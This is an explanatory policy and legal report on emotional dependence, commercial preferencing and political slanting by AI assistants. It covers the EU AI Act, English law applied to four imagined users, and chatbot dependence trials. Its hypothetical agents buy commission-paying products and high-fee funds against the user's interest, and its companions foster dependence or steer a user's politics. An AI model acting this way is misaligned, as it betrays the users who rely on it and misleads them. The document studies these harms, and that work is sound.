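# Harms from AI agents that the law does not easily capture: emotional dependence, market distortion and political influence

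## What the three harms are and what a law needs before it can act

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that adapts to its user and advises or acts for them. The best-known example is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. ChatGPT has more than 100 million users in Europe, according to *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026). People ask assistants to draft letters and compare mortgages, and a fair number also talk to them about their marriages. Researchers and regulators worry about three possible harms: emotional dependence, market distortion and political influence. Each builds up over many conversations, any one of which may be lawful and look harmless, but much of the law deals with a particular wrong that injured a particular person.

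Some assistants do more than talk. An AI agent is an assistant that carries out steps itself, such as comparing products and paying for one. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long study from Google DeepMind, make this part of their definition of an "advanced" assistant, which plans and carries out actions for its user in line with what the user expects. An AI companion is an assistant that someone uses as a friend, confidant or partner, whether or not anyone sells it as one. Goutbeek, an analyst at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, counts ChatGPT as a companion when people turn to it for emotional support, alongside dedicated apps such as Character.AI and Replika. That seems right, since many people who end up with a companion started out with ordinary work tasks. In one survey that Goutbeek cites, 42% of high-school students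 reported that they or a friend had used AI as a friend, and 19% as a romantic partner. (The words "or a friend" make it hard to turn either figure into a rate of use.)

Emotional dependence means relying on an AI assistant for comfort or company in a way that is hard for the user to give up or that crowds out other relationships. For example, an unemployed man who is up late asks an assistant to fix his CV. Its replies are kind, and by spring he spends two hours a night talking to it and has stopped returning his brother's calls.

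Market distortion starts with preferencing, which means favouring some products or sellers in what an assistant shows, recommends or buys, for reasons other than the user's interest. It is called self-preferencing when the favoured products belong to the company that runs the service. For example, a woman tells her assistant to order a kettle and is happy with the one it buys, but it cost £23 from a seller that pays commission, and an equally good one costs £20.

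Political influence here means a gradual shift in what users think about parties, candidates and policies. For example, a voter asks an assistant about rents, taxes and immigration over a year. Every answer is accurate, but the choice of facts slightly favors one side, and she votes for a party she would not otherwise have voted for.

### What a claimant has to prove, and what a regulator needs

Someone who seeks compensation for carelessly caused harm generally has to prove four things: that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, that the defendant breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is a kind the law compensates. The standard of care is the level of caution a court expects of someone in the defendant's position. The kinds of harm the law compensates include bodily injury, property damage and certain financial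 losses.

If the kettle's handle comes off and scalds its owner, the claim is straightforward. Makers of kettles owe their customers care, a careful maker would have tested the handle, the handle caused the burn, and a burn is an injury. The man with the CV has a harder time at every step. It is unclear whether a software company owes its users any duty regarding their friendships. If it does, there is little settled practice to show what a careful company would have done. The company will say that his life caused his isolation, because he was lonely and unemployed before he opened the app. And courts do not put a price on fewer phone calls to a brother. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has applied English law to four imagined users in similar situations. The woman with the kettle has lost money, which helps her claim, but only £3. She would also have to show that the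 assistant owed her something like a duty of loyalty, which requires someone acting for another person to put that person's interests first. The voter cannot point to any loss.

Regulators can act without an injured claimant. They need a rule that covers the facts, evidence of those facts, and the power to order changes or impose a fine. Many rules contain a legal threshold, a condition that the facts must meet before the rule applies, so a regulator's ability to act depends heavily on where the legislator has set it. Evidence is also hard to get because the conversations are private. Goutbeek points out that some harmful patterns may appear only after months of heavily personalised use, which a regulator has no clear way to observe. The company has the records but only limited obligations to share them.

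### Ten million small losses

In an invented example, ten million people use the assistant that chose the kettle, and preferencing costs each of them £3 a year. Together they lose £30 million a year. To sue, a user would have to pay £50 in fees and spend three evenings on paperwork. Even if she were certain to win and get the £50 back, she would gain only £3 for three evenings' work, so none of the users sues.

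This harm is diffuse, meaning that it is small or hard to see for each person but large when summed over many people or a long time. Users could pool their claims, and £30 million is enough to interest a law firm. But somebody has to notice the £3 first, which means redoing the comparison that the user relied on the assistant to make. The firm would then have to show that the same breach cost people money across millions of conversations about purchases as different as kettles, flights and cat food, where some users lost £30 and many lost nothing.

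Small effects on votes add up in a sense, as small losses of money do. If the same ten million people all vote, and a slant in the answers changes the vote of one in every 200, then 50,000 people vote differently, which could decide a close election. Yet none of the 50,000 has lost anything that a court could give back, and the people with the most reason to complain may never have used the assistant.

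In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts harms by whose interest it is. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the members of a group, who may be strangers to one another. Societal harm goes beyond that sum and sets back an interest that society holds as a whole. Smuha's example is a facial recognition system that works worse on people of colour. A person it misidentifies suffers individual harm, and everyone in the same position suffers collective harm. The system also harms society by setting back equal treatment, an interest that even people it never scans share.

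Under this scheme, the £30 million is a collective harm. A swung election is largely a societal harm, because everyone lives under the resulting government. Preferencing is also partly a societal harm, because people who shop without an assistant are worse off in a market where sellers compete for commission deals with assistants. Dependence looks mostly individual and collective, though if enough people withdrew from their friends and families, those friends and families would lose something too.

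Smuha argues that EU law relies heavily on private enforcement to protect against such harms. In principle, a person can bring a case only if they can show a breach of their own right or a demonstrable harm to their own interests. This creates three problems. People may not know that the system harmed them, or may be unable to prove it (what Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem). They may know, but find the harm too small to justify suing, as in the £3 example (the threshold problem). Or they may have accepted the practice in return for something they wanted, and so seem to have waived their protection (the egocentrism problem). The man with the CV likes his companion, so he probably would not sue.

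Smuha's remedy comes from environmental law, which faced a similar difficulty with pollution. A factory's smoke may do each neighbour too little harm to sue over, so legislators added tools that don't depend on an individual showing harm: impact assessments before a project starts, a public agency that monitors the damage, and rights for any member of the public to get information and challenge decisions. The analogy is useful but limited, as Smuha concedes, because an oil spill is far easier to measure than damage to democracy.

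The word "wrongful" also raises a difficulty, because harm can occur when nobody has done anything illegal. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), published by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes effects that come from many design decisions, each lawful by itself, whose combined influence on behaviour is hard to trace to any single actor or violation. In an interview the Board published alongside the analysis, Heidi Lund, who wrote it, says that existing frameworks act mainly when something is illegal or causes clear individual harm. If she is right, there are two gaps. Sometimes a wrong exists but nobody has reason to pursue it, and better enforcement would help. At other times the law has not yet decided that anything wrong took place, so there is no rule to enforce. The Board calls the effects on trade plausible but says that systematic measurement of them remains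 limited.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, seems designed for these cases. It bans certain practices outright, including harmful manipulation. It became applicable in February 2025 and enforceable on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The main guide to its meaning is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

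The article solves several of the problems that private claimants face. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to the national authority, even if they were not injured, and the authority can also act on its own initiative. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers every kind of AI system, including general-purpose chatbots, whereas most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to systems that it classes as "high-risk". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents do not necessarily belong to that class, and Goutbeek reads the Act as leaving companions outside it. The regulator therefore has real power to act under the ban, but it is unclear whether the facts would ever meet the threshold.

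Article 5(1)(a) applies when a company puts an AI system on the market or into use, which is easily satisfied, and three further conditions hold:

- **Technique.** The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Material distortion, as purpose or effect.** The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. People become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and so decide something that they otherwise would not have.
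- **Significant harm.** The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are easier to exploit because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must exploit that vulnerability, whatever technique it uses. Material distortion and significant harm are still required, but nobody has to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because the Act treats that ability as already limited.

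Commentators differ on whether a company must intend the manipulation for the ban to apply. Goutbeek writes that proving purposeful manipulation requires showing intent, which is hard when the behaviour emerged from training and nobody programmed it. The European Commission reads the ban as also covering systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, for instance because their training data contained a lot of manipulation.

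Article 5 does not generally require regulators to prove intent. According to the Commission, a company need not intend the harm. It need not intend the distortion either, because the Act requires only "the objective, or the effect" of distortion. The Act does apply the word "purposefully" to the technique, but the Commission takes this to describe techniques that are designed to undermine free choice or "objectively aim" to do so, whatever anyone intended. A court could read the word more strictly, but it appears only in point (a), so the dispute hardly arises where a system exploits children.

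The practical worry behind it remains, though. The Commission does not count manipulative behaviour as purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the provider took appropriate measures against likely significant harm. Investigators need not prove what the company intended, but they may still have to prove what it could have foreseen and what it failed to do, largely from the company's own records.

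**What counts as distortion.** The Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour, which excludes minor influence. It also excludes lawful persuasion, which works openly and leaves people able to weigh the information. Authorities usually assess the effect on the average member of the group that the system affects, but they may consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, a doctoral thesis in law, objects that EU law rests on mistaken beliefs about human rationality and free will, and that the ban therefore misses a wide range of manipulative practices. This objection has some force for AI companions. The man with the CV knows that he is talking to a machine and that he does it every night. His problem is a habit, which does not fit a test for decisions that went wrong.

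**How much harm is significant.** The Act does not define "significant harm". The European Commission lists factors including the harm's severity, duration and cumulative effects, and the number of people affected. The last two seem to allow diffuse harm to count, but the Commission also writes that the individual effects should always be "material and significant in each case". That appears to exclude a loss of £3 to each of ten million people. A complainant could respond that the Commission also asks authorities to consider systemic and indirect impacts as well as immediate ones. However, its general advice is to read the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines.

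The ban's threshold of significant harm is deliberate. Without it, a company could be fined 7% of its turnover for a chatbot that uses hidden nudges to help people give up smoking, which the Commission gives as an example of manipulation that causes no significant harm. The threshold also leaves a good deal of other manipulation outside the ban.

### Where each harm falls short

Emotional dependence comes closest to meeting the conditions. The European Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and so may cause suicidal behaviour. But it says the ban does not cover a companion whose human-like design makes users more engaged, as long as serious harm, unhealthy attachment and dependency are not reasonably likely. Most of the interesting cases fall between these two. The condition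 on technique is one obstacle, since a companion that is merely very agreeable hides nothing from the user except, perhaps, the cumulative effect. The condition of significant harm is a larger obstacle. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and go unnoticed, which it says makes the harm harder to measure. Causation is also an obstacle, because a provider is not responsible for depression caused by events in the user's life that it could not have foreseen.

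Point (b) protects children better than lonely adults. The Commission treats children's tendency to form attachments to AI systems as a vulnerability due to age, and considers that a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children. It does not count loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can become lonely, so a lonely adult has to rely on point (a), which has additional requirements.

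For purchases, the technique may be fairly easy to establish. An assistant that presents a commission-driven choice as the best one for the user is giving misleading information, which is how the Commission describes deception. (Ordinary advertising, even when AI personalises it, is not manipulative in itself.) The buyer may well have chosen differently had she known about the commission. But the kettle case falls far short of significant harm. The Commission's examples of financial harm involve fraudulent products and predatory loans aimed at people in a dire financial situation. EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so it is better suited to preferencing.

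Article 5 protects people's decisions, which makes it harder to apply when an AI agent picks the kettle and pays for it. One could argue that the agent distorted the woman's behaviour if it led her to approve the purchase, but if she only delegated the task and approved nothing, it is hard to say which of her decisions the agent distorted.

Political influence does not easily meet any of the conditions. An assistant that offers accurate facts and arguments looks like a persuader, and false statements do not automatically change that. The Commission is inclined to excuse accidental errors when the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, though less so when the system is meant for sensitive contexts, which it says include elections. Material distortion is conceivable, because the Commission counts forming opinions and beliefs among the things a system may impair, but someone would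 have to show that a particular slant led people to cast votes they would not otherwise have cast. Harm is also hard to establish because, as Goutbeek observes, being persuaded to vote for another party is not in itself harmful to the voter. He worries that whoever steers the assistants gains power over everyone, which in Smuha's terms is a societal harm.

The European Commission mentions broader societal harms, but mainly as something that may compound physical, psychological, financial or economic harm. Its closest example is a chatbot that exploits migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views, including violence. This is very different from a chatbot that gives slightly slanted answers about rents over a year.

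## English law tested on four imagined users of AI assistants

Article 5 does not protect people in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU and has no statute written specifically for AI. People harmed by an AI assistant there have to rely on general laws, such as data protection and consumer law, and on rules for particular sectors, such as finance. In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *The Regulation of Delegation*, a study of how well those laws would work in England and Wales. According to the firm AWO, its lawyers Alex Lawrence-Archer and Lucie Audibert carried out the legal analysis.

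Few cases about harm from AI have reached the English courts, so the Institute wrote four scenarios in which someone is harmed by using an AI assistant, as Smakman (2025), a senior researcher there, explains in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*. The lawyers then looked for a law that would give each person a remedy. The laws they tried included data protection, consumer protection, contract and human rights law, according to *Advanced AI Assistants*, the law firm Wiggin's summary of the study.

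They found significant gaps in all four scenarios. Sources differ slightly on how serious the Institute considers the problem. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes "no meaningful protection", while the passage Wiggin quotes from the report itself has "insufficient protection". The second claim is safer because at least one of the four users probably has a decent case against somebody.

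The Institute picked situations in which the user is vulnerable or the effects could spread through a whole system, so the four cases cannot show how often the law fails people who use assistants. A lawyer's opinion about invented facts is also not a court judgment. But the method is a reasonable way to look for gaps, because the lawyers know everything that happened. If they cannot find a remedy for an imagined user, a real user who knows much less will probably not find one either.

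### A wellbeing assistant that misses a decline

A "mental wellbeing Assistant" seems attuned to its user's feelings but fails to detect that the user's mental health is getting worse and never suggests professional help. The harms in this scenario are psychological damage that earlier help might have prevented, emotional dependence, and withdrawal from other people. For example, a student might tell the app every night for two months that she has slept three hours, and get a warm reply every time.

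The rules on medical devices would give the student the most protection, if they applied. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The evidence of that intention is the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and advertising. If a company advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression, the chatbot is a medical device, and the company needs evidence that it is safe and does what the company claims. The company also has to report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Smakman writes that the same chatbot marketed as "emotional support" is unlikely to meet the definition. If it does not, the company has none of these duties, even though the student's two months would be the same.

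This is what Smakman means by calling the stronger protections all-or-nothing. The legal threshold here also depends on the company's own choice of words. Gennari, a researcher affiliated with the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, and her co-authors criticise the same feature in EU and American law, and argue that regulators should consider what an AI companion does as well as what its maker says it is for. The Austrian law firm DORDA thinks EU law already works this way. According to its *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, a chatbot that analyses symptoms or suggests diagnoses is a medical device however the company markets it.

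A test based on function would probably cover the student's app. It might also cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, because people describe their symptoms to them too, and an assistant that answers is doing some of what a medical chatbot does. Regulators would then have to treat nearly every assistant as a medical device or draw the line somewhere else. The MHRA is working on the boundaries of "intended purpose". Its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop it held on the subject in February 2026.

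Online safety law does not help the student much either. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. A simple wellbeing app could easily meet all of those conditions. (Two Acts of April 2026 gave ministers powers that they may use to change this, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.)

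That leaves a claim for negligence, which requires duty, breach, causation and a recognised kind of harm. The student's complaint is that the app failed to help her, and English courts are slower to impose a duty to help someone than a duty not to injure them, unless the defendant took on responsibility for that person. Her lawyer would argue that an app takes on that responsibility when it invites people to confide in it. The company's lawyer would point out that the terms of service tell users to see a doctor.

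If the student gets past that, she must show that the company fell below the standard of care. A court judging a human therapist can ask other therapists what a competent one would have done. Smakman says the standard for assistants is poorly defined because the technology is so new. Nobody can yet say with much authority whether a careful company's app would have raised the alarm, or after how many bad nights.

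The student's claim also depends on her injury, because English courts compensate people for recognised psychiatric illnesses but generally not for distress or loneliness alone. The dependence and the withdrawal probably do not count by themselves, but severe depression would. She would then have to prove that a prompt to see a doctor would have made a difference, which depends on whether she would have gone, how long she would have waited for treatment and whether the treatment would have worked. Even a complete record of how the software operated would not establish any of this.

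One route avoids the standard of care: the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Act applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, because software alone is unlikely to count as "goods". The student might therefore have a better claim if the same chatbot had come inside a physical device. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, is reviewing the Act, including its treatment of software.

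### An assistant that buys and invests badly

In another scenario, a "personal AI Assistant" manages a user's purchases and investments and makes decisions that are not in the user's best financial interests. The Institute lists the harms as financial loss and loss of autonomy as a consumer. Suppose this assistant buys the £23 kettle and moves £5,000 of the user's savings into a fund that charges 2% a year, although a nearly identical fund charges 0.2%. She overpays by £3 for the kettle and by £90 a year for the fund.

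The law treats the two losses very differently. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates companies that carry out certain financial activities, including managing someone's investments. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out its expectations for companies that build AI agents for financial services, including technology companies and social media platforms. Technology companies could come under financial regulation as their products become able to arrange borrowing, make payments easier and take investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

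If the company behind the assistant is an authorised financial firm, its customer is fairly well protected. Financial Institutions News reports that the FCA expects such firms to meet its Consumer Duty when they use AI agents, so they must act to deliver good outcomes for their customers. She can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, so even £90 may be worth pursuing. If the company never obtained authorisation, it may be committing an offence, but the ombudsman will generally not be able to help her.

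None of this applies to the kettle, so she can rely only on general consumer law, which restricts misleading sales practices, and her contract with the company. A contract claim depends on what the company promised, and few companies promise that their assistant will find the best price. Negligence law offers little help with either loss, because English courts seldom award compensation for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's affairs.

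Her position would be clearer if a human agent had done the shopping. A human agent normally owes a duty of loyalty and may not take a secret commission from the seller. An AI assistant is not a legal person, so it cannot owe anyone a duty. Perhaps the company owes one instead, but Smakman lists the legal status of an assistant's "decisions" among the questions that existing legal frameworks were not built to answer.

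She also needs evidence. The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, entitles her to know how the company uses her personal data and to have a copy of it, which should include her conversations with the assistant. Smakman points out that the information about data use is general and does not cover how the assistant operated in a specific case. The user may therefore learn that the company uses her past purchases to personalise recommendations, but she will not learn why the assistant put the expensive fund first or whether the fund's manager paid for that position.

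Better records would help. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, wants organisations that use AI agents to keep traceable logs, according to PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*. It also wants meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The logs might settle the question of the fund, but the company holds them. A court could order the company to hand them over during a lawsuit, though she would need some reason to suspect a problem before suing.

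Smakman thinks that the law puts too much of this work on users. Assistants encourage people to trust them, and people who trust an assistant tend to stop checking what it does, so they may never notice a loss. Their trust may also count against them in court, because courts can expect claimants to have taken opportunities to limit the damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the similar example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. A court would probably reduce that driver's compensation. But Mills & Reeve, another law firm, notes that courts are less likely to find fault with people who use AI outside business. The owner of the savings is more likely to have her compensation reduced if she saw the 2% charge and ignored it than if she never looked.

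### A legal-advice assistant that gets the law wrong

A legal centre offers an AI assistant that helps people on legal aid draft responses to housing and benefits claims. The assistant gives incorrect advice to one of them, who loses income or an entitlement as a result. English law helps this person more than the users in the other scenarios, because there is a professional organisation to sue. Lawyers must use reasonable skill and care, and according to Whittaker this duty covers their use of AI, so a lawyer who fails to check an AI system's output properly may be negligent. An organisation that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf will also generally be liable for the chatbot's careless false statements.

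The developer is harder to hold liable. Smakman doubts that failing to stop an assistant from "hallucinating", or making up, legal information would clearly breach the standard of care. Whittaker's summary is more favourable to the user. It describes the developer of a narrowly targeted application as likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and wrong legal advice is about the most foreseeable harm that a legal-advice tool could cause. But the user would still have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, which is difficult if every available model sometimes invents legal rules.

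So the legal centre may have to pay for a fault in software it did not write. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have less money and are not in the best position to prevent harm. If the user had asked a general chatbot instead, there would be no legal centre to sue, and the rules for lawyers would probably not apply, because anyone in England may give ordinary legal advice.

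### A companion that shifts its user's politics

The last user talks to an AI companion about many subjects, including politics. The companion gradually reflects and reinforces one ideological position, and the user's views become more intolerant. The Institute lists the harms as political manipulation, distortion of opinion and undue influence on public opinion. The scenario assumes that the companion caused the change in the user's views, but experiments are needed to test whether chatbots can change people's views this much.

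He has no claim in negligence, because English courts do not compensate people for a change of opinion. It is also hard to imagine him suing, since he would have to tell a judge that political views he presumably still holds are an injury.

Human rights law protects freedom of thought and expression, but the Human Rights Act 1998 gives people claims against public authorities, and the company that runs the companion is not one. If the companion only talks to one person and does not search the web, the Online Safety Act has the same gap as for the wellbeing app.

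Data protection law looks more promising. Under the UK GDPR, political opinions are a special category of data that companies may use only under stricter conditions, and a companion that remembers its user's views on immigration is storing such data. Some companies may well be breaking the rules already. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin found that the policies of AI companion apps lacked key information required by UK and EU law, including a valid legal basis for using personal data. A regulator could make a company correct this, but the company could then rewrite its policy, obtain proper consent and let the companion continue the same conversations.

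Laws about false statements do not fit well either. *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) observes that the traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a claim of deceit requires that the developer or user intended the AI to produce a false statement, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. A companion can influence a user heavily without saying anything false, by agreeing with him and mentioning facts that support his side. If it makes false statements about a politician, the politician may have a claim for defamation, but the user does not.

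Smakman concludes that the law gives no clear recourse for influence on opinion or for emotional harm, and of the four scenarios, this one supports that conclusion most fully. It is less obvious that the law should provide a remedy. Newspapers and relatives change people's politics all the time, and a court that awarded compensation for a changed mind would have to decide which changes were for the worse. Smakman accepts that the risk itself may not be new, but she thinks it is new that a company can influence many people at once, in personal conversations, after learning what each of them believes, and possibly with hidden commercial interests. That seems right, but it is a better argument for making companies disclose what they have built their companions to promote than for giving this user a right to sue.

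### The argument that existing law can cope

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which promotes the use of English law for new technologies, published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. Lavy, Munden and four colleagues drafted it for the taskforce, whose chair is the Master of the Rolls, one of the country's most senior judges. It does not bind judges, although the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects them to consider it.

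The drafters start from the fact that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be liable for anything. Responsibility has to rest with the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. Contracts will allocate much of that responsibility, and negligence will usually cover the rest. The drafters see "no conceptual reason" why courts could not apply negligence to harms caused by AI failures. According to Freshfields, they also think a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable when a system causes harm by acting autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen that kind of act. A company whose agent invests other people's savings could therefore be liable for harm the agent causes.

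Their main reservation is about causation. A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. If an AI system is opaque, it may be impossible to work out what it would have done if its developer had been more careful. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that certainty on this point "might await the outcome of cases", but that the gap was more theoretical than real.

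Lavy's example was mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Some workers had breathed in asbestos at several companies and could not prove which company's dust had made them ill. Under the ordinary test they would all have lost, so the courts allowed them to claim against any employer that had materially increased the risk. The taskforce also notes that when several parties each contribute to one harm, it may be enough to show that a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage.

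It is unclear how much either principle would help the student. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes material contribution as applying only where there are several wrongdoers, and the other causes of her depression are more likely to be insomnia, exams and a break-up. Courts have sometimes been more generous in medical cases where the other cause was the patient's own illness, so her lawyer would have an argument. But she would be asking the court to extend the principle to a new kind of case, which would be expensive.

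Whittaker, who was a member of the taskforce's expert group, lists data protection, competition claims and the formation of contracts by AI among the subjects it excluded. The taskforce considered only unintentional harm, so it did not analyse a company that deliberately builds its assistant to favour sellers who pay commission. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters had chosen not to say what the law should be.

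The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition and consumer law. All four also hold that existing legal frameworks apply to AI agents, according to *DRCF*, a note by the law firm Ashurst on the forum's research. In October 2026, they explained how these frameworks apply in the forum's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). In November, they wrote to ministers about what they expect from companies that launch personal AI agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open" across the regulators.

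### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two sides answer different questions. The taskforce considered whether an English court could hold somebody liable for harm from AI, while AWO considered whether a particular user would get an effective remedy. The law can allow a claim that still brings the user no remedy, and this is probably the student's position. A judge would not throw out her claim merely because it involved a chatbot, but she could easily lose it for lack of evidence. The two sides also agree on some of the gaps. The taskforce accepts that strict liability does not cover software on its own, and that someone harmed when nobody is at fault may have to bear the loss.

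The regulators' position that existing law applies to AI agents also allows for harms that the law does not cover. Ofcom lists chatbots that it has no power over, and says that any change is a matter for government and Parliament. In April 2026 the regulators' forum warned that AI agents were outpacing existing oversight and making liability and consent less clear, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

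They do differ on how far to trust the courts to fill the gaps. The taskforce's confidence rests on the common law's good record of adapting to new technology. But judges can only adapt the law in the cases that people bring. The workers with mesothelioma had a fatal disease, knew that asbestos had caused it, and were owed enough money to make a long legal fight worthwhile. Someone who loses £90 a year to a badly chosen fund may not know that she has lost anything, and the man whose politics changed has no legal claim to bring. The courts will therefore probably deal first with serious injuries and large business losses, and reach diffuse harm late or never.

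Waiting to legislate still has some merit. A statute written in 2026 might fix a standard of care for assistants that looks silly by 2029, whereas judges can take account of professional guidance as it appears. Mishcon de Reya notes that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has already published such guidance for its members. The argument is weaker for AI companions, because their makers have no equivalent profession to write it.

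Parliament's human rights committee sided with the critics in September 2026, when it called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and asked the government for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. AWO's legal director, Ravi Naik, appears as a witness in the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), so the committee's view is not entirely independent of the study, but the committee also received more than 70 written submissions. The government's reply was due by 14 November and had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

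Wiggin reported at the time that the Institute planned to follow its study with concrete recommendations within a few months. The Institute does not seem to have published any specific to assistants by early December 2026. According to Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026), the Institute's Elsa Donnat has proposed four governance steps for regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes that help companies bring new AI products to market. These steps would not give any of the four users a remedy.

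## Trials of whether chatbots make people emotionally dependent

The lawyers who tested English law could assume that the wellbeing app had made the student dependent and withdrawn. A real claimant has to prove it, and surveys of users are not much help. If a survey finds that heavy users are lonelier, the reason may be that lonely people turn to chatbots. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. The groups start out alike on average, so the condition is probably the reason for any difference between them at the end.

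Many people use AI in ways that could make them attached to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, taken before they began a trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, though only 4% did so daily. Such conversations make up about 3% of use on ChatGPT and Claude, according to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

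### Five minutes a day with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (anything they liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive or "problematic" use, and emotional dependence, meaning distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

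The differences between the groups were small, and some were the opposite of what one might expect. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice ended up slightly less dependent than people who typed (regression coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one, on a 1-to-5 scale). People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own.

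Even these results need careful interpretation. The engaging voice kept people talking for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for typing, so controlling for time spent can hide part of the voice's effect or create a false one. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), notes that dependence was first measured at the end of week one. Any attachment that formed in the first few days therefore counts as part of the starting point. Average dependence at that stage was 1.45 out of 5, so most participants were hardly dependent.

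The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell a little over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain these changes.

In the trial's most worrying result, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use. But participants chose how long to spend with it. All were given the same instruction, and some stayed longer than others, up to an average of 28 minutes a day. The analysis adjusts for how lonely they were at the start, but it cannot adjust for everything that happened afterwards. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in week two may well talk to the chatbot more and feel lonelier because of the breakup, even if the chatbot has no effect on him.

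*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. It found that sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. A year is a more realistic period for dependence to develop than a month, but users chose how much to use the app, and only 439 of the 1,182 people first surveyed answered the second survey.

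A later analysis of the ChatGPT trial, by Shi and colleagues, gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. It examined whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% over the month and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for a human fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Those assigned impersonal topics showed almost no change. Participants were assigned to these groups at random, so differences in personality are unlikely to explain the results.

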